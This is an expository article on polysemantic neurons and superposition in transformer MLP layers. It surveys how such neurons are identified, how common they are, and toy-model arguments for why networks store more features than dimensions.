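# Polysemantic neurons and the width of MLP layers in transformers

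## Neurons, features and the residual stream

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of a neural network that responds to several kinds of input with nothing evident in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. An older example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats, the fronts of cars and the legs of cats. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) considered whether some subtle property common to cats and cars might explain this. They used feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step until it strongly excites a chosen neuron. The resulting images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a hidden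 common factor.

Such neurons hinder mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's weights and activations what algorithm it runs. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately. Some neurons do have a single meaning. InceptionV1, a vision model, has neurons that detect curves, and several independent lines of evidence support that reading of them. But *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that the problem seems to be worse in transformer language models than in vision models.

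### What a neuron reads and what it writes

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of d numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. At any depth, this vector is the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. MLP ("multilayer perceptron") layers, which many papers call "feed-forward" layers, contain the neurons and work on each token's vector separately.

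An MLP layer computes

y = W_out · f(W_in · x + b)

Here x is the residual stream vector after a normalization step rescales it. W_in has n rows and d columns, and b has n entries, so W_in · x + b is a list of n numbers. The function f acts on each number separately. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is the simplest choice; GELU is a similar but smooth function. W_out has d rows and n columns, so it turns the n results back into d numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream. A neuron is one of the n hidden units, and its activation is its value after f acts.

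The equation splits neatly by neuron, as Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, sets out. Neuron i owns one row of W_in, call it r_i, and one column of W_out, call it c_i. Its activation is a_i = f(r_i · x + b_i), and the output of the whole layer is the sum

y = a_1 c_1 + a_2 c_2 + … + a_n c_n

The row determines which inputs activate the neuron, because the dot product r_i · x is large when x points in the direction of r_i. The neuron adds its column to the stream, scaled by its activation. Oskin's main model has the architecture of GPT-2 small, with d = 768, n = 3,072 and no bias terms, so each neuron has 1,536 weights, half in its row and half in its column. The width ratio, n/d, is 4.

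The polysemantic neuron in the first example receives only one number from the residual stream, so Korean text and HTTP requests must both push x along the same row. The neuron also adds the same column c_i in either case, so later layers can only distinguish the two using other neurons.

Many recent models use a gated version of the layer:

y = W_out · ( f(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_in · x) )

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each neuron now has two reading vectors, a row of W_gate and a row of W_in, and still one writing vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied twelve such models. The Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi models among them use SwiGLU, where f(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, and the Gemma models use GeGLU, where f is GELU. Gerstner and Schütze imagine a neuron whose gate row detects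 that a verb should come next and whose other row detects the word "review" as a candidate. The neuron acts strongly only when the gate is open. If the second dot product is then negative, the activation is strongly negative and the neuron subtracts its writing vector from the stream. A gated neuron can therefore be strongly active in two ways, with opposite effects, and someone who looks only at its highest activations can miss one of them.

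### What counts as a feature

The things a polysemantic neuron responds to are called features. In the broad sense, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents or uses, such as the text being in Korean or a quotation still being open. Researchers don't agree on a much more precise definition. *Zoom In* defines a feature in its glossary as "a scalar function of the input", which excludes very little.

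In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions of a feature. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", though it looks like a mixture of two. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a protein-folding model such as AlphaFold may have learned but chemists have not discovered. The third counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They loosely adopt this third definition but concede that it is slightly circular.

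The circularity matters more here than it did for their purposes, because the question here is whether more neurons will separate the features. Defining features as things that each get their own neuron in a large enough network comes close to assuming that they will. The broad sense of "feature" is vaguer but doesn't assume an answer.

Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that researchers disagreed about whether neural networks contain meaningful features at all. Sceptics held that people had misread the supposedly interpretable neurons. A neuron may also look polysemantic only because the person studying it lacks the relevant concept. *Softmax Linear Units* acknowledges that some deep commonality between a cat's paw and the front of a car can't be ruled out, but says it is simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated things. That seems right for examples like this one.

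### Directions, and which of them are special

Most work on the subject assumes that networks represent features linearly. Each feature i has a direction v_i, a fixed vector, and if the features are present with strengths s_1, s_2 and so on, the activation vector is

s_1 v_1 + s_2 v_2 + … + s_m v_m

The best-known evidence that features are represented linearly is arithmetic on word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Linear representations are also convenient, because a neuron begins by taking a dot product and can therefore pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step, whereas a nonlinear code would take further layers to decode. A feature can still be an arbitrarily complicated function of the text, since only the step from features to activations has to be linear. In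 *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues regard the assumption as well supported but not trivial, and they allow that nonlinear representations are possible.

Whether we should expect the directions to line up with individual coordinates depends on the vector. The model reads from and writes to the residual stream only through matrices. If we apply any rotation to the output of every matrix that writes to the stream, and the inverse rotation before every matrix that reads from it, the two cancel. The stream's coordinates change, but every neuron has the same activation as before and the model makes the same predictions. So the architecture gives individual coordinates of the stream no more significance than random directions.

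The same trick fails inside the MLP layer, because f stands between the two matrices. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1). ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives about (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves that unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). With ReLU, the only harmless changes are reordering the neurons and rescaling them by positive factors. The neurons therefore form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture singles out their coordinates. This makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons, and asking what a neuron means becomes sensible, but a clear answer isn't guaranteed.

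In practice, trained models do show special coordinates in the residual stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters and d = 1,280 had between 20 and 60 coordinates with extreme values. They then took a version of the model whose normalization step treats all directions alike and rotated its stream at random. The loss barely changed, so the model's function did not depend on those coordinates. When they trained models with a random rotation between the stream and the layers, performance held up and the extreme values disappeared from the stream. They tentatively attribute the extreme values to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update of each weight separately and so favours the coordinates in which the weights are stored. The claim that the stream has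 no privileged basis is best read as a claim about the architecture, since training can still produce special coordinates.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

Olah and colleagues used the words "polysemantic" and "superposition" together in 2020. They had found a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer had no such neuron, and the car feature was spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Since the network had a pure car neuron before it mixed the feature with others, they doubted that the mixing was unavoidable. They named this arrangement superposition. In 2021 *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* applied the idea to the residual stream, which has to carry the outputs of far more neurons than it has dimensions. The two papers of 2022 then distinguished polysemanticity, an observation about neurons, from superposition,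 a hypothesis about why it happens.

A representation is in superposition when it holds more features than it has dimensions. The features can't all have perpendicular directions, so some directions overlap, and one active feature disturbs the reading of another. This disturbance is called interference. For example, three features can share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If the first is present at strength 1 and the others are absent, dot products with the three directions give 1, −0.5 and −0.5 instead of the correct 1, 0 and 0. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives a formal test in which the feature directions are the columns of a matrix V, and there is superposition if VᵀV, the matrix of their dot products, has no inverse.

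Neurons can be polysemantic without any of this. Take two gated neurons and two features, cat and car, and let cat have the direction (1, 1) and car the direction (1, −1). The first neuron fires for both. The second goes positive for cats and negative for cars. Anyone inspecting them would report two polysemantic neurons. Yet half the sum of the two activations gives exactly the strength of cat, half the difference gives exactly the strength of car, and neither disturbs the other. There are two features in two dimensions, and the basis has merely been rotated away from the neurons. (ReLU neurons can't go negative, but directions such as (2, 1) and (1, 2) make the same point with a skewed basis in place of a rotated one.)

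Conversely, each neuron can respond to a single feature even when the residual stream is in superposition, holding more features than it has dimensions. In the earlier example, three features lie in a plane, so d = 2. Suppose the layer has three ReLU neurons without biases, each reading along one of the three directions. When only the first feature is present, the neurons receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns this into 1, 0, 0, so each neuron responds to one feature. With only two neurons, either one of them would respond to more than one feature or the layer would drop a feature.

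### Two kinds of sparsity, and three counts

The word "sparse" has two meanings in this literature. One is feature sparsity, a property of the data, which means that few of the features a network might represent are present in any one input. For the synthetic data in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues set each feature to zero with probability S and otherwise draw its strength at random between 0 and 1. With 10,000 features and S = 0.99, about 100 are present at a time. Superposition depends on this kind of sparsity because without it, interference cancels the gain from representing extra features, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) notes.

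Activation sparsity means that few of the layer's n neurons are active on any one input. Feature sparsity and activation sparsity do not imply each other. If each of those 100 features independently drove a random tenth of the neurons, and their effects did not cancel, a given neuron would be inactive only about three times in 100,000, so sparse features would make almost the whole layer active. In the other direction, Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time and still found polysemantic neurons.

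That leaves three counts: the d dimensions of the residual stream, the n neurons of the layer and the m features. (The letters vary between papers. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses n for features and m for dimensions, and Oskin uses m for neurons.) A model's designers choose d and n but not m, which is hard even to estimate. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of one 512-neuron layer with sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct a model's activations using a wide layer with few active units. They chose how many features each autoencoder would have, from 512 to 131,072, so these numbers don't measure how many features the layer has.

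An MLP layer can have more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions and still have far fewer neurons than features. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, four times the number of residual dimensions, but that would be few if the layer had to handle 100,000 features. In the example of three features in a plane, adding a third neuron was enough to give each feature its own. It is an open question whether features in a language model separate in a similar way as n grows while d stays fixed.

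## How polysemantic neurons are identified and how common they are

Calling a neuron polysemantic is a claim about everything that activates it, but researchers can only examine a sample. They read the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, test how well a written description predicts its activations, or choose a feature in advance and search for neurons whose activations track it. These methods can give different results for the same neuron, so an estimate of how common polysemantic neurons are is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

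### Reading the strongest examples

In the simplest method, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records one neuron's activation at every token and keeps the passages with the highest values. A person reads these passages and judges whether one description fits them all. Geva, Schuster and colleagues, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), had graduate students do this for a 16-layer language model, and they found an average of 3.6 patterns among each neuron's 25 strongest passages. A pattern could be as simple as a shared last word, so a neuron's patterns weren't necessarily unrelated concepts.

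The passages that activate a neuron most strongly are a small and unrepresentative sample. A neuron active on 1 percent of a million tokens has 10,000 activations, so the top 25 are only 0.25 percent of them, all from one end of the range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) reports that even neurons that stand out for one concept also respond to others, and that different concepts tend to activate the same neuron at different levels, with little overlap. The top passages for such a neuron would all come from the concept that activates it most strongly, so the neuron would look monosemantic.

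Some numerical measures also ignore weaker activations. *TopK Language Models* (2025) scores how selective a neuron is by averaging its activation on each token of the vocabulary. It then keeps only the tokens whose average is above a high threshold (70 percent of the 99.9th percentile of such averages) and checks whether they have similar meanings. A neuron could respond at half the threshold to thousands of unrelated tokens and still count as selective. *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses several language model agents together to explain polysemantic neurons, also starts from high-activation text.

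Reading the passages that activate a neuron most strongly works well when the neuron rarely fires, but some neurons fire on most tokens, and for these the exceptions are more informative. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes seven neurons in one language model that each fire on between 79 and 91 percent of tokens. One of them fires on 88 percent and stops firing at the boundaries between clauses. Another fires on dollar signs, dates, names and most other things, but hardly ever on the words "natural" and "social".

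Reading the passages that activate a neuron can also make it look polysemantic when it has only one function. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Some OPT neurons respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the text is about. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons are each active in certain ranges of positions and together cover every position. The passages that activate one of these neurons have no topic in common, so a reader who didn't check position would probably call it polysemantic.

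### Scoring a written description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both describing what a neuron responds to and checking the description. They gave GPT-4 passages with a neuron's activation marked beside each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description, for example that the neuron fires on references to films and characters. A model then used the description to predict the activation at each token of a passage shown without activations. The automated interpretability score measures how closely the predictions follow the real values. The team did this for all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each.

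For only 5,203 of those neurons, or 1.7 percent, did the description capture more than half of the variance in the neuron's activation. It is tempting to read this as the number of monosemantic neurons in GPT-2 XL, but a small calculation shows why that would be wrong. Suppose a neuron has activation 1 for a rare feature A, activation t for an unrelated and equally rare feature B, and 0 for everything else. A description that mentions only A leads to a prediction of 1 for A and 0 elsewhere. The share of the variance that this prediction captures (the square of its correlation with the real activation) is approximately

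1 / (1 + t²)

If the neuron responds equally to both features, t is 1 and the description captures half of the variance. If it responds half as strongly to B, the description captures 80 percent, and if it responds a fifth as strongly, 96 percent. A neuron with two unrelated meanings can therefore easily pass the half-variance mark if one of them is weaker. It can also pass if the description lists both meanings.

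The other 302,000 neurons are not all polysemantic either. A low score may mean only that GPT-4 wrote a bad description, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by humans. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's responses to them. A neuron with a single function that is hard to describe, like the positional neurons in OPT, would probably score badly too.

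*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons in two stricter ways. The first test checked whether the neuron activates on all text that refers to the concept and on no other text. The second checked whether intervening on the neuron changes the model's behaviour as expected if the neuron carried the concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal effect. So 1.7 percent is probably too high an estimate of the share of neurons that GPT-4's short phrases describe exactly.

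### Starting from the feature

Sparse probing starts from a feature, rather than from a neuron, and looks for the neurons that track it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues chose a feature, such as the text being in French, and labelled passages by whether they had it. They then trained a linear classifier (a probe) to predict the label from the activations of at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 does well, a single neuron tracks the feature. If accuracy keeps rising as k grows, the information is spread over several neurons.

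In "Finding Neurons in a Haystack", Gurnee et al. probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, they found polysemantic neurons that each respond to many short word sequences. No single neuron identifies a phrase such as "social security", but a handful together identify it well. In the middle layers, some single neurons seemed dedicated to broader properties of the context, such as the language of the text.

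A probe can show which neurons track French, but not what else those neurons do. This problem is worst for rare features. Suppose a feature is present in one token out of 10,000, and a neuron fires on every such token and on 1 percent of all others. If half of the test examples have the feature, using the neuron alone as a classifier gives 99.5 percent accuracy. In ordinary text, however, about 99 of every 100 activations occur on tokens without the feature. Probes can also find only features that someone has labeled.

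### Where one concept ends and another begins

All of these methods require deciding what counts as the same thing. A neuron that fires on "dog" and on the Spanish "perro" responds to two words but one concept. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) reports that during training, some neurons in multilingual models become increasingly reliable indicators of the same concept in different languages. When the researchers used Spanish text to identify neurons for a concept and then manipulated them, the model produced coherent English text rather than Spanish. It would be odd to classify these neurons as polysemantic, as a count of distinct words would.

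A forum post titled *Polysemanticity is a misnomer* takes this idea much further, suggesting that the network has its own basic concepts and builds most everyday concepts by combining them. A neuron that seems to represent several everyday concepts may then represent one basic concept they share. As with the supposed common factor between cats and cars, nobody can test this without an independent way to find the basic concepts.

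Conversely, a repeated word can make a neuron look polysemantic when it isn't. A neuron that fires on "bank" in sentences about both loans and rivers may only detect the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much of the overlap between activations comes from shared words. They took 407 English nouns and verbs with two distant senses each, from a corpus in which people had labelled the sense of every word. They then compared MLP activations for pairs of sentences that shared both the word and its meaning, only the word, only the meaning (as with synonyms), or neither.

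In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing only the word produced more overlap than sharing only the meaning. In Llama 2 70B, for instance, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared only the word and 0.076 for pairs that shared only the meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa divide this gap by the difference between the pairs that shared both and the pairs that shared neither:

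R = (word only − meaning only) / (both − neither)

In GPT-2 small, R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word matters less in later layers. Cosine similarity stays the same when both activation vectors are rotated together, so these numbers can't show what individual neurons do, although comparing which neurons were active gave the same ordering. The token vectors already give an R of 0.71 before the first layer, so most of the effect in that layer may come simply from the input being the same word.

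They also tested individual neurons, calling a neuron sense-selective if its average activations for the two senses of a word were more than two standard deviations apart. Fewer than 1 percent of neurons in GPT-2 small qualified. Of the neurons that responded most reliably and specifically to a given word, 67 percent barely distinguished its senses. Sparse autoencoders had the same problem, since 18 to 36 percent of the features active on these words responded to both senses. In GPT-2, an autoencoder with four times as many features did about as badly.

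Word detectors account for some of the reported polysemanticity. Ait Hou and Hwa studied neurons that a standard measure flags as polysemantic and found that about 57 percent of the pairs of inputs that activate them share a word. They had chosen only words with several senses, so the figure can't be applied to text in general. When they corrected the measure for word detectors, between 6.5 and 10.4 percent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 small lost the label. They call this a conservative lower bound, because the correction considers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. If it is roughly right, about nine in ten of the flagged neurons remain polysemantic. Anyone who reads top-activating passages should check whether they all contain the same word, but word detection doesn't explain neurons whose triggers share neither word nor meaning.

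### Surveys of trained models

Voita and colleagues recorded only whether each OPT neuron was active, rather than relying on written descriptions. This is easy in OPT because its neurons use ReLU, so an inactive neuron has an activation of exactly zero and any activation above zero counts as active. Across more than 20 million tokens of varied text, many neurons never fired, including over 70 percent of those in some layers of the largest model. These "dead" neurons may be useless, or they may respond to something too rare to appear in the text. Either way, a layer can have far more neurons than are ever active on ordinary text.

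Many of the other neurons in the early layers were token detectors. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as one only if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its activations, and it fired at least 95 percent of the time when those tokens appeared. The tokens were usually variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schooling". These neurons are about as clearly monosemantic as a neuron can be. The largest model has 5,351 of them, which is only about 0.2 percent of the neurons in its 64 layers of 36,864 each. Many of the rest may be monosemantic in some other way, since the test only detects neurons that respond to individual tokens.

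Even a neuron with a single trigger may have two effects. More than 80 percent of the token detectors remove the current token from the residual stream, by writing a vector that points away from the tokens they detect, and also make likely next tokens more probable.

Dead neurons and token detectors were concentrated in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers handle shallow patterns such as individual words, which are few enough for some to have their own neurons, while later layers handle a much larger range of meanings. This explanation fits their data, but they did not test it. In Pythia, Gurnee and colleagues found polysemantic neurons in the early layers and apparently dedicated ones in the middle. The two results are compatible because an early layer can dedicate neurons to some common words and still have to share neurons among phrases. Token detectors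 make up a tiny fraction of OPT's neurons, and a model's vocabulary has only tens of thousands of tokens, while the possible sequences of two or three tokens run into the billions.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) looked for neurons that recur across training runs by comparing the activations of GPT-2 models trained from five different random seeds on 100 million tokens of text. Between 1 and 5 percent of neurons had counterparts in other models that consistently fired on the same inputs, and these neurons usually had clear interpretations. A mixture of meanings that arose by accident in one training run would be unlikely to recur with a new seed, so this kind of search favours neurons with one meaning. The other neurons aren't necessarily polysemantic, because two models could also divide the same material into different but equally clear concepts.

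Each of these surveys found that only a small minority of neurons pass its test for being clear, simple or repeatable. Subtracting these percentages from 100 does not give the share of polysemantic neurons. But together with the many polysemantic neurons people have found by hand, the surveys make it very likely that such neurons are common in ordinary language models.

### Comparing larger and smaller models

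The evidence on model size is mixed. In OPT, larger models have more dead neurons and more token detectors, and their other neurons fire less often. In Pythia, Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models use fewer neurons per feature on average. Some features gained a dedicated neuron as the models grew, others split into finer features that each had their own neuron, and others showed no clear change. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, OpenAI's automated descriptions of neurons worked less well on larger models, possibly because neurons in later layers are harder to explain.

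Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, found no consistent relationship with size. They used an indirect measure that Gurnee and colleagues had proposed, based on a neuron's weights. The idea is easiest to see in a plane. Suppose q features have directions spaced evenly around a circle, only one is present at a time, and a ReLU neuron should output 1 for its own feature and 0 for the two on either side. If the neuron reads along its feature's direction with weights of length w and has bias b, then

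w + b = 1 and w · cos(360°/q) + b = 0

With four features, the weight vectors have length w = 1 and the bias b is 0. With eight, w is about 3.4 and b is about −2.4. As the features become more crowded, the weight vectors get longer and the bias gets more negative, so a strongly negative product of w and b suggests that the layer contains many tightly packed features.

By this measure, GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL are more monosemantic than GPT-2 medium, but the still larger GPT-Neo 2.7B is less monosemantic than all three. Among the Pythia models, the 410-million-parameter model scores higher than the 6.9-billion one, and the 1-billion model scores lower than the 1.4-billion one. The measure is only indirectly related to what neurons respond to, since a strongly negative bias might also keep a monosemantic neuron from activating when its input is noisy. Scores can also change when model size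 does not. They rose in the earlier layers of GPT-2 models when Yan and colleagues trained the models on human preferences with direct preference optimization.

Small details of the architecture also affect sparsity. The OPT model with 350 million parameters has no dead neurons, and its early layers aren't sparse like those of the other OPT models. Voita and colleagues point out that it normalizes activations after each attention and MLP block instead of before.

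None of these comparisons isolates the width of the MLP layer. GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models have a width ratio of 4 at nearly every size, so d and n grow together, and larger models usually have more layers too. The Pythia models share their training data, but a comparison between families, such as GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, changes the data as well as the dimensions. If a larger model has more dedicated neurons, the cause could be its wider MLP layers, its wider residual stream, its depth or its training. To measure the effect of the width ratio, researchers have to train models that differ only in n.

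### Small circuits made of neurons

Polysemanticity led many researchers to stop using neurons as their unit of analysis and to train sparse autoencoders instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge this shift in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". The model's preference, m, is the score it gives the correct verb form minus the score it gives the wrong one.

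They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on m and kept the top k as a circuit. They then fixed every other neuron at its average activation over a set of prompts and measured how much of the preference survived:

faithfulness = (m with the circuit only − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

"Nothing" here means that all neurons are fixed at their averages. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. It should also be complete, meaning that fixing only the circuit's neurons at their averages removes the preference. Between 100 and 200 neurons were enough to nearly meet both criteria, while Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons. A neuron counts separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. With the best method tested for ranking neurons, the circuits were about as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features. The Gemma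 2 models gave similar results.

Earlier studies often treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as its neurons. Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times smaller when they instead used the true neurons, which are the activations after the nonlinearity and before W_out. This is expected, because each neuron's writing vector spreads its effect over the 4,096 coordinates of the output, which has no privileged basis. Part of the apparent evidence against neurons therefore came from studies that measured output coordinates instead.

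This doesn't show that the neurons in the circuit are monosemantic, because a neuron used for one task may also represent features that the task doesn't involve. For example, a layer might have 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features, with each feature using five neurons. A task that depends on one feature would then have a circuit of five neurons, or 0.5% of the layer. But the layer would have 50,000 links between features and neurons, so the average neuron would take part in 50 features. If the prompts for the task contain only one of those 50, testing the neuron on them won't show its role in the other 49.

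The test prompts are narrow, since they follow four sentence templates and differ mainly in their nouns and verbs. The neurons outside the circuit keep their average activations, so they can still supply what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a verb should come next. The 100 to 200 neurons in the circuit carry the difference between singular and plural, which is only part of what the model needs to finish the sentence.

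Arora and colleagues examined neurons from one of these circuits and found several that respond to grammatical number, including one that fires on plural nouns in several languages. The pattern is less clear for a neuron in layer 30, which activates positively at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negatively on plural verb and noun forms in other languages. The automatic descriptions of other neurons in the circuit mention chemical production, train stations and counts of sisters. Some of these descriptions may be wrong, but the circuit's neurons don't all seem to be devoted to agreement.

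Their best evidence for meaningful single neurons comes from questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 important neurons and picked out by hand 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. Their groups included neurons for Texas, for states in general and for naming a capital. Scaling one neuron from the capital-naming group up or down changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. So one neuron can have a large and understandable effect across many examples of a task, whatever it does on other text.

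Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLP layers may have let models represent more features while each input still depends on few neurons. If so, neurons in newer models could each have more meanings while the circuits for individual tasks stay just as small.

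## Why a network represents more features than it has dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a network has more useful features than dimensions, and makes smaller errors by letting features overlap than by leaving most of them out. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested this with a network that only compresses a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the list. The network is small enough to understand almost completely.

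### A network that only stores features

The input x lists the strengths of m features. The matrix W has d rows and m columns, with d smaller than m, and the network computes

h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

Column i of W, written w_i, is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every direction, so the reconstruction of feature i is

x′_i = ReLU( |w_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) x_j + b_i )

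The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference from other features. Training minimizes the average of

Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where the importance I_i stands for how much feature i matters to the task.

Without the ReLU, overlap never pays. For independent features, the loss of the linear network behaves like

Σ I_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_i · w_j)²

One part of the loss shrinks as more features get directions of length 1, and another part grows as those directions overlap. The best linear network with d dimensions gives the d most important features perpendicular directions and leaves out the rest.

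The ReLU changes this. Suppose only feature i is present, at strength 1. The output for an absent feature j is then ReLU(w_i · w_j + b_j), which is zero if the overlap is negative. It is also zero if the overlap is positive but too small to outweigh a negative bias. Two features with opposite directions therefore disturb each other only when both are present, which seldom happens if they are rare. (Many other features may be present too. What matters is whether the features that overlap occur together.)

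A trained network could drop a feature, give it its own dimension or make it share dimensions with others. Some networks had two dimensions for five features of varying importance. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored the four most important as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

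### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, two equally important features share one dimension. Each is present with probability p, independently of the other, and when present, its strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The calculation below is simplified, is not taken from Elhage and colleagues, and compares only two of the possible sets of weights.

The first option is to store one feature exactly and drop the other, with W = (1, 0). The network can only output a constant for the dropped feature, and the best constant is its mean, p/2. The cost is then the feature's variance. Since the average square of a uniform strength is 1/3, this is

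p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

The second option is to store the features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. Then h = x_1 − x_2, and the outputs are ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). If at most one feature is present, both outputs are exact. If both are present, which has probability p², the output for the stronger feature is too low by the strength of the weaker one, and the output for the weaker one is zero. Both errors are therefore equal to the smaller of two uniform numbers, whose average square is

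∫ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 2(1/3 − 1/4) = 1/6

The total cost is p² · 2 · 1/6 = p²/3. Sharing is cheaper when

p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4

Dividing by p and collecting terms gives 7p/12 < 1/3, or p < 4/7. At p = 0.01, sharing adds about a hundredth as much loss as dropping a feature. The loss from dropping a feature is roughly proportional to how often it occurs, while the loss from sharing is proportional to how often the two features occur together.

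The choice also depends on importance. If the second feature has importance I, no greater than 1, dropping it adds I(p/3 − p²/4) to the loss, and sharing the dimension adds (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing gives the lower loss when p < 4I/(2 + 5I). This limit is 0.16 when the second feature is a tenth as important as the first. If both features are more common than that, the network does better to drop the less important one and give the other the whole dimension.

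Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each of many combinations of rarity and relative importance. They found that the three outcomes occupy regions with mostly sharp boundaries, which they compare to phase changes in physics. In a comment published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case without biases exactly. He found another solution for common, important features, in which both weights are about 1/√2 and the network stores the sum of the features. For two equally important features, the loss for this solution is the average of (x_1 − x_2)²/2, which is again p/3 − p²/4, so the limit of 4/7 does not change. McGrath also found that the best weights can shift gradually as rarity changes, which explains why one part of the boundary is blurred.

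With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the network stored more features per dimension as the features became rarer. The ratio stayed at two over a wide range of rarity, where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features stored, as long as many more features were available. So in this model extra dimensions don't necessarily reduce the overlap, because the network can fill them with features it previously dropped.

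### Many directions fit, but few can be active

At most d directions can be perpendicular in d dimensions, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 1/√d in size, and the probability that its size exceeds some limit ε is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). A set of m directions has about m²/2 pairs, so a random set contains, on average, fewer than one pair above the limit if m is below exp(dε²/4). In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, this allows about 30 million directions with no dot product above 0.3 in size.

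Some overlap is unavoidable. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use a classical result called the Welch bound, by which the largest overlap among m directions of length 1 is at least

√( (m − d) / (d(m − 1)) )

Among any three directions in a plane, at least one pair must overlap by 1/2 or more, the overlap of directions 120 degrees apart. For 100,000 directions in 768 dimensions, this minimum is 0.036, which is also the typical overlap of two random directions, so a more careful arrangement can't help much. The square of this overlap roughly halves when the number of dimensions, d, doubles. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Liu and colleagues that links strong superposition to errors roughly proportional to 1/d.

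The directions therefore fit easily, but it is harder to tell from h which features are present. If k features are present at strength 1, each adds its overlap with an absent feature's direction to the dot product of h with that direction. When the directions are random, these overlaps vary in sign, and their sum is typically about √(k/d) in size. Suppose there are 100,000 features in 768 dimensions, and the network counts a feature as present when its dot product exceeds 1/2. If the interference is treated as normally distributed, then on average fewer than one absent feature would be wrongly counted as present when 10 features are present, and about 8,000 would be when 100 are present.

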